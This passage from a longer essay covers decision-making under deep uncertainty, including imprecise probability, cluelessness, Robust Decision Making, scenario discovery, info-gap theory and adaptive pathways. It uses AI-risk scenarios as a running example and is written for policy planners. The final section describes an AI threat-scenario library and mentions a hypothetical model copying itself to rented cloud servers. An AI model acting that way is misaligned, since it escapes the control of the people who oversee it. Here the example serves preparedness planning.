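Removing extreme answers reduces this power, but an extreme adviser is sometimes right. A planner could instead accept only estimates that come with a model and some evidence for it. This resembles the requirement that structured models be justified, although someone must still judge which justifications are good enough.

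The range can also hide who is responsible for the decision. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that a wider set of probabilities in the worst-case rule may reflect poorer information, greater caution, or both. If analysts widen the range from 0.85–0.95 to 0.70–0.95 because they think the government should be careful, they have made a political choice that looks like a technical one. Under the smooth rule, analysts could supply p and ministers could decide how strongly to penalise bad results, so each group would answer for its own part. But this requires the analysts to agree on p, and they may have used a range because they couldn't agree. In that case, they can still give ministers the thresholds. The worst-case choice between b and r then depends on whether the ministers take seriously any estimate of p below 0.82.

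## When scenarios cannot be fully ranked

A planner who accepts a range for p, the probability of the gradual-progress model M1, can still say something about how the scenarios rank. If p can be anything from 0.70 to 0.95, the scenarios have these probabilities:

| Scenario | At p = 0.70 | At p = 0.95 | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (misuse) | 3.70% | 3.95% | 1 or 2 |
| B (loss of control) | 6.70% | 1.95% | 1, 2 or 3 |
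| C (concentration of power) | 2.70% | 2.95% | 2 or 3 |

Misuse is one percentage point above concentration of power at every value of p. Loss of control is above both at one end of the range and below both at the other. The planner can therefore rank misuse above concentration of power, but she can't rank loss of control against either of them. This kind of incomplete ranking is called a partial order.

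The theory behind this approach is imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief by a set of probability distributions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. Its example is the belief that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, where it is hard to see what evidence could favour a probability of 0.75 over 0.75001. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the demand for a single number "false precision".

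Being unranked differs from being tied, because a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but can leave unranked options unranked. Suppose action a halves misuse and action b halves loss of control. If the planner were sure that p was 0.85, the two would tie, and improving a so that it leaves 0.1 percentage points less risk under both models would make it the better choice. If p could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95, the same improvement would leave them unranked, because the improved a is still worse than b at one end of the range and better at the other.

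### Two tests for permissible actions

A partial order may not name a best action, so theorists ask which actions are permissible. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several tests, of which two are the most widely discussed:

- Maximality: an action passes unless some single rival is better under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility: an action passes if it is at least as good as every rival under at least one distribution in the set.

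By the earlier thresholds, b is best when p is below about 0.82, r when it is between 0.82 and 0.90, and a when it is higher. The range from 0.70 to 0.95 spans all three intervals, so a, b and r are all E-admissible. They also pass maximality, because each is best at some value of p in the range, so no rival beats it throughout. If the planner narrows the range to 0.70 to 0.80, b is best throughout and only b passes either test. By contrast, the worst-case rules described earlier usually pick one action even when the planner knows nothing about p.

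The tests can disagree when there are more than two options. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. The sure payment is never the best of the three, so it fails E-admissibility. But neither of the other bets beats it at every possible bias, so it passes maximality. Troffaes sees this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility, because choosing randomly between the first bet, with probability 20%, and the second, with probability 80%, is better than the sure payment. It has an expected payoff of 2.40 however the coin is biased. Similarly, if action r cut every scenario by 18% instead of 20%, it would never be best, but neither a nor b would beat it throughout the range.

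A cruder test, interval dominance, rules out an action only if its best expected result is worse than another action's worst. By this test alone, the planner couldn't reject doing nothing, because the risk under that option, 8.85% to 13.1%, overlaps with the range for every action. Yet each action is better than doing nothing at every value of p. Troffaes avoids this problem by first removing any option that does worse than another whatever happens. Readers can't make that check if an analyst publishes only a range for each option.

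New evidence changes the whole set of values for p, because the planner applies Bayes' rule to each one separately. If an event occurs that is twice as likely under M2, the rapid-progress model, as under M1, the range moves from 0.70–0.95 to 0.54–0.90. After three such events, if they are independent under each model, the range is 0.23–0.70. This range is wider than the original, but the choice is clear because b is best at every value in it. But if the planner claims to know nothing about p and so starts with every value from 0 to 1, no evidence of this kind will narrow the range.

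All three actions remain permissible as long as the range extends below 0.82 and above 0.90. The choice here therefore doesn't depend on the exact ends of the range, which are open to the objection that nobody can say why it should start at 0.70 and not 0.71.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Widening the range of p doesn't help if neither M1 nor M2 is right. The planner's weight for that case goes to a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the listed models is right". To update that weight, she needs a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. That probability depends on which unlisted models the catch-all contains and how plausible each one is, and she can't describe any of them.

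Suppose an analyst gives model M1 a probability of 72%, model M2 18%, and a catch-all for models she hasn't listed 10%. She then sees an event that had a 20% chance under M1 and 40% under M2. If the event was impossible under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability falls to zero. If the event was certain under it, the probability rises to about 32%. She can't narrow that range without estimating how likely the event was under the catch-all. She can still compare M1 with M2, because the odds in favour of M1 over M2 halve whatever that likelihood is.

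Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, examine a puzzle about such possibilities: people can't choose what they are unaware of, and a new possibility always surprises them, yet they seem to learn in which situations to expect surprises. A planner could use what she has learned to set the catch-all's weight. If an unlisted development had upset three of the last ten official AI forecasts, a weight near 30% would be a reasonable start. She could learn little from that record about whether the next surprise will favour misuse or loss of control.

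Discovering a new model can also require changing the weights on the old ones. Suppose the planner gave M2 20% because she thought rapid progress had a 20% chance, and someone then points out M3, in which progress is rapid but systems are obedient. Some of M3's weight should come from M2 rather than all of it from the catch-all, because her 20% was for rapid progress of either kind.

### The argument from cluelessness

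Philosophers have used uncertainty of this kind to argue that people often can't tell which action does more good. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates a harmless form of the problem from a serious one. Helping an old lady across the road is an example of the harmless form. It delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants could be a dictator. But not helping her could just as easily lead to a dictator, so these possibilities cancel out in expectation.

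The serious form, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, arises when we have specific reasons to expect good side effects from an action, other specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out malaria bed nets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between the two forms fails, which would make the problem more widespread.

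Work on AI risk can have serious side effects. Research on controlling AI systems (action b) might prevent a disaster, but it might also make the systems more useful and so speed up their development. At p = 0.80, b would lose its narrow lead over r if it made M2 just two percentage points more likely.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, builds a stronger argument on this:

1. The difference in expected value between two uses of money comes almost entirely from their effects over the very long run.
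2. Evidence about those effects is too incomplete and conflicting to support a single probability distribution, so a rational person holds a set of them.
3. The set is so broad that, for many pairs of options, some distributions favour one option and some favour the other.
4. A rational person strictly prefers an option only if every distribution in the set favours it, as maximality requires.

Someone who cares only about doing the most good therefore need not prefer the bed nets to a charity that grants wishes to sick children, even though the nets save a young child's life for about $4,500 and an average wish costs about $7,500. This is because even a tiny change in the chance of human extinction could outweigh both benefits. Mogensen expects the same result for projects that aim to reduce extinction risk directly, including those that spread awareness of the dangers of AI, because there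 is little evidence that they work.

Mogensen admits having no proof that the set must be so broad, and relies on intuition instead. The choice of test also matters. If the bed nets are harmful because they increase the population, a charity that funds family planning may be better than both the bed nets and the wishes. If there is some such alternative under each distribution, granting wishes is never the best option, so it fails E-admissibility. It could still pass maximality, because the alternative that beats it might differ from one distribution to another. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are correct, but knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

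In 2025, DiGiovanni went further in a series of essays, *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*. Mogensen's argument is mostly about how to weigh known considerations, while DiGiovanni's is about consequences that people have not thought of or can describe only vaguely. It has three premises:

- To justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an ideally informed version of herself would judge its total consequences to be better.
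- If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, neither a precise estimate nor an intuitive best guess provides such a reason.
- Her understanding of consequences across all of space and time is that coarse.

According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, the call for a 2026 essay competition on the argument, the conclusion is that an impartial altruist has no justified judgment about which action does more good. This applies to choosing between AI risk and other work, and to choices within AI safety. A person can still have reasons to be honest or to protect those around her, so the conclusion doesn't imply that nothing matters.

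The argument is a bigger problem for a philanthropist who wants to improve the whole future than for a government that wants to prevent disasters in the next ten years. The government still has to consider side effects, but it can ignore effects centuries from now and can check some of its predictions. But if its officials justify a policy by the value of all future generations, they need an answer to the argument.

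### Does a decision need a precise probability?

Bayesians respond to cluelessness as they do to other deep uncertainty, by making a precise estimate, however rough, and acting on it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats cluelessness as fragility in our estimates, meaning that further evidence or thought could easily change them. Suppose two planners both put p at 0.80, but one expects a month of study to move her estimate by one percentage point and the other expects 15. Both should choose b if they must act today, but the planner with the fragile estimate has more reason to do the study first.

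This reply shows how a person can act without being confident, but DiGiovanni's objection is that the estimate is arbitrary. If nothing supports 0.80 over 0.85, nothing supports b over r either. A Bayesian can answer that a rough guess is still better than picking at random. Short-range forecasting, where people soon find out whether they were right, provides some evidence for this, but nobody has comparable evidence about effects centuries from now.

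Greaves questions whether people should feel paralysed when choosing between charities. Choosing a career and deciding whether to go to war also involve conflicting reasons with no standard way to weigh them, and most people do not feel paralysed by those choices. But people can often correct a poor career choice when they see how it turns out, and they can't do this with effects in the distant future.

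Elga gives a more formal defence of precise probabilities in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a person knows that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. The second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the chance of heads could be anything, each bet on its own has an expected value between −$10 and $15. Both maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit her to refuse the first bet and then the second, turning down a certain $5. Elga argues that no good decision rule for imprecise probabilities can prevent this, so rational people must have precise probabilities.

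A narrower range doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose one bet loses $2 if M1 is right and wins $10 if M2 is, and another wins $3 if M1 is right and loses $9 if M2 is. Taking both guarantees a $1 gain. Yet if the planner puts p, the probability that M1 is right, between 0.70 and 0.95, they may refuse each bet, because the first has a negative expected value when p is above 0.83 and the second when p is below 0.75.

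Chandler and others answered that one rule does forbid refusing both bets. A person following this rule judges each option by its worst case and thinks ahead. She sees that if she takes the first bet, she will also take the second, because that turns a possible $10 loss into a certain $5 gain. If she refuses the first, she will also refuse the second and gain nothing. She therefore takes both. Elga accepted this point in an erratum. It only partly defends imprecise probabilities, because the worst-case rule has the problem with free information described earlier.

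Another answer, from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, is that a rule can permit refusing both bets without being a bad rule. A person can also compare whole plans instead of single bets. Taking both bets is better than refusing both, whatever the bias, so maximality rules out the plan of refusing both. But someone who has already refused the first bet still has no reason to take the second. Elga's argument therefore shows that people with imprecise beliefs should plan related choices together, but it doesn't give them evidence for a precise number.

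Some comparisons also hold when the probabilities are very imprecise. Suppose the planner gives the catch-all a weight of 10% and keeps the odds between M1 and M2 within the same range. Misuse still ranks above concentration of power unless concentration of power is more than nine percentage points more likely than misuse under the unlisted models.

### Working with a partial order

An analyst can report tiers instead of a full ranking, which works if the scenarios fall into groups with clear gaps between them. In the running example, they don't. Loss of control can't be ranked against misuse or concentration of power, but putting all three in one tier for that reason would hide the fact that misuse ranks above concentration of power. Listing each scenario's possible ranks, as in the table at the start of this section, keeps more information. However, busy officials may overlook a scenario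 that could rank anywhere from first to last, even though it may be the one most worth studying.

A funder can instead spread money across the unranked options. Greaves observes that many donors who feel clueless already hedge by giving something, but less than they otherwise would. But being unable to rank two options is not in itself a reason to fund both. Suppose the planner divides her budget equally between a and b, and half the money buys half the effect. The remaining risk is then 10.50% at p = 0.70 and 7.38% at p = 0.95. Action r leaves less risk at both values, 10.48% and 7.08%, and at every value in between. The equal split is therefore not permissible, even though a and b each are.

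The result changes if the first money spent on a programme does the most good. If half the budget buys 70% of each action's effect, the split leaves between 6.8% and 9.5%, which is better than a, b or r at every value of p in the range. A funder should therefore find out how quickly returns diminish before dividing the money. Spreading it too thinly can also leave every programme too small to work.

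The planner can also choose between unranked actions on other grounds, such as which is easier to reverse, which has more public support or which the law already requires. These may be good reasons, but because they decide the choice, she should state them openly and not present the result as a finding about risk. She also needs to keep track of her earlier choices. Suppose she is running the improved version of a, switches to b, and later switches to the original version of a. Maximality permits each switch, because neither version of a can be ranked against b, yet she ends up with an action that is worse under both models than the one she started with. She can prevent this by comparing each new proposal with the options she has given up as well as with the current programme.

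## Choosing actions that hold up under many models

A planner who can't rank her actions still has to choose one. She can start with a plan instead of a forecast and look for the conditions under which the plan fails. In the running example, action a (which halves misuse) leaves a risk of 6% under M1, where progress is gradual and systems are mostly obedient, and 23.5% under M2, where progress is rapid and control is weak. The planner can see that a is weak under M2 without knowing how AI will develop. She can then try to improve the plan, or consider whether M2 is likely enough to justify choosing another.

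This reverses the "predict-then-act" order, in which officials agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, critics think that order gives advisers a reason to understate uncertainty, because they have to appear confident in the forecast behind their advice. Starting with plans can also help people who will never agree about the future, since they may still agree on what to do.

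### Exploratory modelling

Part of this approach grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight from an unreliable model was worth.

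Steven Bankes, then at RAND, distinguished two uses of a model. In consolidative modelling, researchers gather the known facts into one model, validate it, and then use it as a stand-in for the real system. In exploratory modelling, they run a model many times with different assumptions to see what follows from each set, without treating any set as the correct one.

An early study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert shows why this can be necessary. Their economic model had 30 uncertain inputs. They searched for combinations of input values that reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000 but were otherwise as different from one another as possible, and kept 1,611. Projected emissions for the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten across these combinations, so matching the historical record did little to narrow the range of projections.

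Exploratory modelling can cover uncertainty about a model's structure as well as its parameters if researchers build rival causal links into the model and switch them on and off. It cannot explore possibilities that nobody has built into the model.

### Robust Decision Making step by step

Robust Decision Making, the method that Lempert and colleagues proposed in 2003, puts exploratory modelling to work on a particular choice. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* lists five steps:

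1. Frame the decision. The people involved list their goals, the plans they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control, and the models that connect these.
2. Run each plan through many simulated futures. A future is one combination of values for all the uncertain inputs.
3. Find the conditions in which each plan fails to meet its goals.
4. Compare the trade-offs between plans, including what each one costs.
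5. Revise the plans, add new futures to test them against, and repeat.

A planner doesn't need probabilities until the fourth step, and their use there is limited. If she has found that a fails under M2, she can calculate that b, which halves loss of control, is the better choice if M2 is more than 15% likely. Averaging gives the same threshold, but this way she doesn't have to choose a value for p, the probability of M1, first. Her colleagues can then debate whether M2 is more or less than 15% likely, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

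### Scenario discovery

When analysts test a plan against thousands of futures with dozens of inputs, they need a computer search to find what the failures have in common. This search, called scenario discovery, produces a "box", a simple rule that restricts a few of the inputs, such as "demand grows by more than 2% a year and rainfall drops by more than 10%".

Two measures describe how good a box is:

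coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Suppose analysts test a plan for AI safety in 200 futures, and it fails in 40. These are some boxes they might find:

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 200 | 40 | 100% | 20% |
| Rapid progress | 100 | 38 | 95% | 38% |
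| Rapid progress and weak control | 45 | 34 | 85% | 76% |
| Very rapid progress and very weak control | 20 | 19 | 47.5% | 95% |

Nearly every future in the last box is a failure, but it leaves out more than half the failures. The second box contains almost all the failures, along with many futures in which the plan works. The third is probably the most useful, though choosing it is a matter of judgement. Analysts also prefer boxes that restrict few inputs, because officials have to understand the result.

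The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) is still the most common algorithm for this search, according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026). PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It then compares possible cuts, each of which removes either a thin slice from the top or bottom of one numerical input or one category from an input such as "type of government". It makes the highest-scoring cut and repeats the process, which leaves a series of shrinking boxes for the analyst to choose from. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small. At the end, it can add slices back if that improves the box.

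The way PRIM scores a cut affects the result. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) gives an example with 110 simulation runs, of which 30 are of interest. One input has three categories and the other is a number between 0 and 2. If PRIM makes the cut that leaves the highest density, it removes a whole category and loses five of the 30 runs of interest. If it divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, it takes a thin slice of the numerical input instead.

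Some invented slice sizes show why. If the category held 40 runs, removing it would raise the density from 27% to 36% (25 of the remaining 70), a gain of about 0.21 percentage points per run removed. Removing a slice of six runs with none of interest would raise the density only to 29%, but the gain per run would be larger, at about 0.26 points. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested both ways of scoring on 20,000 runs of a European energy system model with 46 uncertain factors. The second way of scoring produced boxes with higher coverage and density.

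PRIM has more trouble when failure depends on how two inputs compare. Suppose a plan fails whenever AI progress outpaces progress on control. On a chart with one input on each axis, the failures fill a triangle, so a rectangular box either misses some of them or includes many successes. Other algorithms can draw slanted boundaries, but the one that ter Horst and colleagues tested did not outperform PRIM. Slanted boundaries are also hard to explain to officials because each one depends on a weighted sum of several inputs.

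### A water plan in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region of southern California. In 2005, slightly more than half of its water came from a local groundwater basin, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. By 2025 it planned to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water. The agency was confident that this plan would work in the climate of the past, but it had not examined how the plan would perform if the climate changed.

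RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan. Climate scientists combined projections from 21 global models, which suggested that by 2030 the region's summers would be 0.1 to 2°C warmer. Winter precipitation might rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The scientists then generated hundreds of possible monthly weather sequences. The RAND team fed these into a simulation of the region's water system and varied other assumptions, such as how quickly the recycling programme would grow, how much water new buildings would need and what imports would cost.

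The plan worked well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. The team therefore concentrated on 200 futures in which precipitation declined, and calculated the plan's total cost over 35 years in each. The total included shortages, which the team priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imported water. The team counted the plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the agency would pay if all its assumptions were right. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. In one of those failures, supplying water cost $3.4 billion and shortages added $1.9 billion.

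Scenario discovery showed that very high costs were likely only if three things happened together: precipitation fell a lot, climate change severely affected imports, and less water seeped naturally into the groundwater basin. This gave the agency more specific conditions to watch for than climate change in general.

The team then tested eight alternatives. Four added measures immediately and made no later changes. The other four also tracked the agency's reserve, the gap between available supply and demand. If the five-year average reserve fell below a set level, the agency would improve water efficiency further and capture more storm water. Allowing the original plan to update in this way reduced the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. Adopting every measure at once eliminated almost all the failures.

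Early action was unusually attractive here because the agency expected local water to be cheaper than imports, so doing more at once would also save money. It was harder to put a monetary value on the drawbacks, such as the demands on staff time and political goodwill. The agency used the results to defend its existing plan to partners and to argue for the more ambitious measures. This account comes from the organisation that developed the method, and it was published too early to show how the revised approach would work in practice.

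### Do the futures hide probabilities?

The share of failures, nearly 120 of 200, depends on which futures the team tested, so it should not be read as a 60% chance of failure. The team had left out all the futures in which precipitation did not decline. Including them would have lowered the share without changing the plan or the climate. Critics can therefore object that analysts who refuse to give probabilities bring them back by choosing which futures to test. Leaving a future out gives it no weight, and counting failures gives equal weight to every future included.

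In the running example, the range of p that an analyst tests can decide which action the analyst recommends, even if the analyst never states a probability for any value of p. Suppose the analyst tests values at equal intervals from 0.70 to 0.95 and picks the action that is best in the most cases, a rule that decision theorists call the domain criterion. Action b is best in 48% of cases, r (which cuts every scenario by a fifth) in 31% and a in 21%, so the analyst recommends b. If the values run from 0.80 to 1.00 instead, a is best in 51% of cases and b in only 10%, so the analyst recommends a.

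*The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives one reason to be cautious about assigning probabilities to scenarios: a set of scenarios seldom covers everything that could happen. If each energy scenario specifies an exact path for the price of electricity, the real price will almost certainly follow none of them, so it is unclear what the probability of a scenario would mean. The experts who wrote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2000 emissions scenarios came under pressure to name the most likely one, but refused because they thought it would be misleading.

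The objection is weaker against scenario discovery than against counting. The three conditions that threatened the water plan would still threaten it if the team had tested twice as many dry futures, and the agency could ask climate scientists how likely those conditions were. Some comparisons also hold whatever probabilities the futures have. If the 30 futures in which the updated plan failed were all among the 120 in which the original failed, the updated plan would be at least as likely to stay within the cost limit. But the analyst still has to decide how far each range extends, and the search can't find failures outside those ranges. A careful study would therefore report which futures it left out and whether a wider range changes the recommendation.

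### What makes an action robust

A robust action does acceptably across many models, but there are several ways to define "acceptably". *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) shows that most definitions consist of three choices: what to measure in each future, which futures to take into account, and how to combine the results into a single figure.

The simplest measure of an action is its result, here the risk left after it. An analyst can also measure regret, the difference between an action's result in a future and the best result available in that future. Under M1, the best action is a, which leaves 6%, so the regret is 1.5 percentage points for b and 0.4 for r. Under M2, the best is b, which leaves 15%, so the regret is 8.5 points for a and 5 for r. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the action with the lowest maximum regret.

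The third option is to record only whether a result is good enough. Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", having noticed that people often look for an option that meets their requirements and don't search for the best one. Suppose the planner requires a risk of at most 7% under M1 and at most 20% under M2. The table compares these criteria with three that use the risk itself:

| Criterion | a | b | r | Choice |
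|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk in the best case | 6% | 7.5% | 6.4% | a |
| Lowest risk in the worst case | 23.5% | 15% | 20% | b |
| Lowest average with equal weights | 14.75% | 11.25% | 13.2% | b |
| Lowest maximum regret | 8.5 points | 1.5 points | 5 points | b |
| At most 7% under M1 and 20% under M2 | fails under M2 | fails under M1 | passes | r |

Each of the three actions is the right choice under at least one criterion. Satisficing favours r because r avoids a bad result under both models, even though it isn't the best action under either. But r only just meets the limit under M2, and no action would pass if that limit were 19%. If the limit under M1 were 7.5%, b would pass as well. Satisficing is easiest to defend when the limits have an independent justification, such as a legal standard for drinking water.

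Regret has a different weakness, because adding an option can change the order of the others. Suppose a fourth action is proposed that leaves only 2% under M1 but does nothing under M2, leaving 25%. The best result under M1 is now 2%, so b has a regret of 5.5 points there. The maximum regret for r is still 5 points, so the planner switches from b to r, even though nothing about either has changed and the new action comes last, with a maximum regret of 10 points. Some theorists consider this switch irrational. A defender can answer that regret measures missed opportunities, and the new proposal shows that b misses a large one if M1 is right.

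### The price of protection

Maximum regret also doesn't depend on how likely each model is. At p = 0.99, the expected risk is 6.2% with action a and 7.6% with action b. A planner who minimizes maximum regret would still choose b, accepting an extra 1.4 percentage points of expected risk to guard against a case she considers very unlikely. *Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) describes a conventional rule that avoids this, in which water managers keep investing until the cost of reducing the risk further equals the benefit. But the paper warns that a system designed this way may not be robust if the climate or other conditions change.

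The objection holds when a planner applies maximum regret mechanically. She can limit the problem with a version included by McPhail and colleagues, which judges each plan by the 90th percentile of its regret and so ignores the tenth of futures where its regret is highest. She can also look for protection that adds less expected risk. At p = 0.99, r leaves only about 0.4 points more expected risk than a, and under M2 it would leave 20% instead of 23.5%. No criterion settles whether that protection is worth the added expected risk, so she has to judge that herself.

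The objection also relies on a probability, because action a has a lower expected risk than action b only if M2 is less than 15% likely. A planner who turned to robust actions because she had no good evidence about p can't easily show that M2 is that unlikely.

### How often the criteria disagree

Studies of real systems suggest that disagreement like that in the table is common. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman et al., 2015) compares ways of generating plans, sampling futures, measuring robustness and identifying the most important uncertainties for urban water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. These choices led to substantially different plans, and some common definitions of robustness had undesirable effects on the ranking.

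They recommend that analysts search for plans by computer instead of comparing a few chosen beforehand. They also favour satisficing with several requirements at once, which the people affected help to set. Setting requirements this way suits a water system, where customers and towns can say how often they would tolerate restrictions. It is harder when the people affected can't agree on an acceptable level of harm.

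McPhail and colleagues attribute agreement or disagreement between criteria partly to how similar the criteria are in the three choices, and partly to how the plans perform across the futures. In the running example, the worst case and maximum regret both lead to b because a and r lose far more under M2 than b loses under M1. McPhail and colleagues tested their explanation on water supply in Adelaide, the management of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine.

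Different decision criteria sometimes give similar results. McPhail and colleagues cite a study by Lempert and Collins in which this happened with maximising expected utility, taking precautions and minimising regret. In the North Carolina study, the two criteria based on regret tended to agree. A planner can therefore try several criteria before arguing about which is correct, since the argument is unnecessary if they all favour the same plan. If they favour different plans, she should choose a criterion for reasons she can state, and before she sees which plan it favours.

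### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, offers another definition of robustness. The planner starts with a best guess and a result that she needs to achieve. She then asks how wrong the guess could be before an action no longer achieves it. If her best guess for the probability of M1 is p₀ and the highest expected risk she can accept is c, the robustness of an action x is:

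R(x) = the largest h for which H(x, p) ≤ c at every p within h of p₀

As before, H(x, p) is the expected risk left after action x. With a best guess of 0.95, the three actions have these values:

| Highest acceptable risk | a | b | r | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.036 | fails at the best guess | 0.031 | a |
| 8% | 0.064 | 0.017 | 0.068 | r |
| 9% | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.141 | b |

In the last row, b keeps the risk within 9% as long as p is at least 0.80, 0.15 below the best guess. The table also shows that a small change in the acceptable risk can change the choice. A planner who insists on a very good result has to rely on her best guess being nearly right, but she can protect herself against larger errors by accepting a slightly worse result.

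The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this is a poor test when uncertainty is severe, because the search begins at the best guess and stops at the first failure. For example, an unknown quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with a best guess of 50. Plan X fails only between 53 and 54, while plan Y works only between 45 and 55. X has a robustness of 3 and Y has 5, so Y counts as more robust, although X works over 99% of the range and Y over 10%. If the best guess may be badly wrong, a plan's performance near it is weak evidence of its performance elsewhere. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is less novel than its supporters suggest, since it is a version of Wald's worst-case rule applied to the area around the guess.

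Supporters can reply that a best guess usually contains some information, and that how a plan performs near it matters more than how it performs at values nobody expects. This is reasonable if the guess comes from good data, but then the uncertainty is not very deep. The objection makes no difference in the running example because risk falls steadily as p rises. An action that fails at one value of p also fails at every lower value, so searching the whole range would give the same order. The objection matters when a plan can fail at one value and work again at values further from the best guess, as X does. Before using info-gap theory, an analyst can test for this by running the plan through futures far from the best guess, as in Robust Decision Making.

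### Adaptive pathways

Allowing the water agency's plan to update removed about three-quarters of its failures. In an adaptive plan like this one, the planner decides now what to do first, what to monitor and what would make her change the plan. The things she monitors, such as the level of a reservoir, are called signposts, and the value at which she acts is called a trigger.

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways is a method for planning a series of such changes. Planners work out the conditions in which each action would stop meeting the goal, then draw a map of the actions that could replace it. Suppose a dike gives enough protection until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and the sea is rising one centimetre a year. If a new barrier takes 15 years to build, the trigger for starting work has to be a rise of 35 centimetres or less. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*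 reports that the Dutch government uses the method for flood risk and water security, and that regional flood managers in New Zealand used it for a long-term plan.

Triggers can also make protection against remote cases cheaper, because a planner doesn't have to pay for all of it at the start. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used Robust Decision Making to test plans for the Colorado River in 23,508 futures. In the simulations, a manager checked the levels of two large reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. If they fell below set values, the manager started the next project on a list. Bloom later compared plans of this kind with two fixed ones. Continuing with current management did worst in dry futures, and building everything regardless did worst in wet ones because much of the investment was unnecessary. The plans with triggers had more balanced results,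 though they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

The planner in the running example could set triggers too. Suppose she starts with p = 0.95, where a is the best action, and watches for warning signs that are each twice as likely under M2 as under M1. If the signs are independent under each model, the first one she sees lowers p to 0.90, and a is still narrowly the best. A second lowers p to 0.83, where r is best, and a third lowers it to 0.70, where b is best. She can write these steps down in advance so nobody has to reopen the whole argument each time a sign appears.

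A simpler adaptive plan is to start with a and switch to b if M2 turns out to be right. If the risk is spread evenly over the period and the switch comes halfway through, the plan leaves a 6% risk under M1 and 19.25% under M2. This is better than r under both models. It also meets the limits of 7% and 20%, which only r met before. The advantage over r disappears if the switch comes after about 59% of the period.

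This calculation assumes that the trigger never fires by mistake. A false alarm halfway through would add 0.75 points of risk under M1, while a trigger that failed to fire under M2 would add 4.25 points. A planner who gives both models a substantial probability should therefore set a sensitive trigger and accept some false alarms.

Evidence can also arrive too slowly. Bloom simulated a planner on the Colorado River who in 2012 saw a 25% probability that supply would decline severely. In the simulation, it did. By 2040, after decades of low flows, she had ruled out a future without any decline but was still not certain that the decline was severe. Planners can at least measure a river every year. If a danger gives little warning, or if the harm is irreversible by the time the trigger fires, a plan that depends on changing course later offers much less protection than the simulation suggests.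 The planner then has to put protection in place at the start, or choose a first action that gives her more time to respond.

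## Attempts to plan for AI risks without a settled forecast

Planners on the Colorado River could test their plans in thousands of simulated futures because hydrologists know how to model a river. Nobody has a comparable simulation of how governments, companies and AI systems will affect one another, so people planning for AI across many futures have mostly relied on written scenarios and expert judgement.

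The most explicit attempt is a pilot study that Mengesha and four colleagues carried out in the summer of 2026. They think it is easier to say what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. For example, officials may have no idea how likely an unreleased AI model is to copy itself to rented cloud servers, but they can still ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let them shut the servers down.

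### A scenario library and a list of capabilities

The team used four classes of threat: loss of control, power concentration, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. For each class they chose three questions with two possible answers, then looked for a scenario that fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the questions were whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intends the outcome, whether access is concentrated, and whether the AI system acts without human approval.

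When several scenarios fit one combination, the team preferred the more severe. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

The aim was to choose varied scenarios and state the choices openly. A narrow set can distort planning. In an older US government list of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

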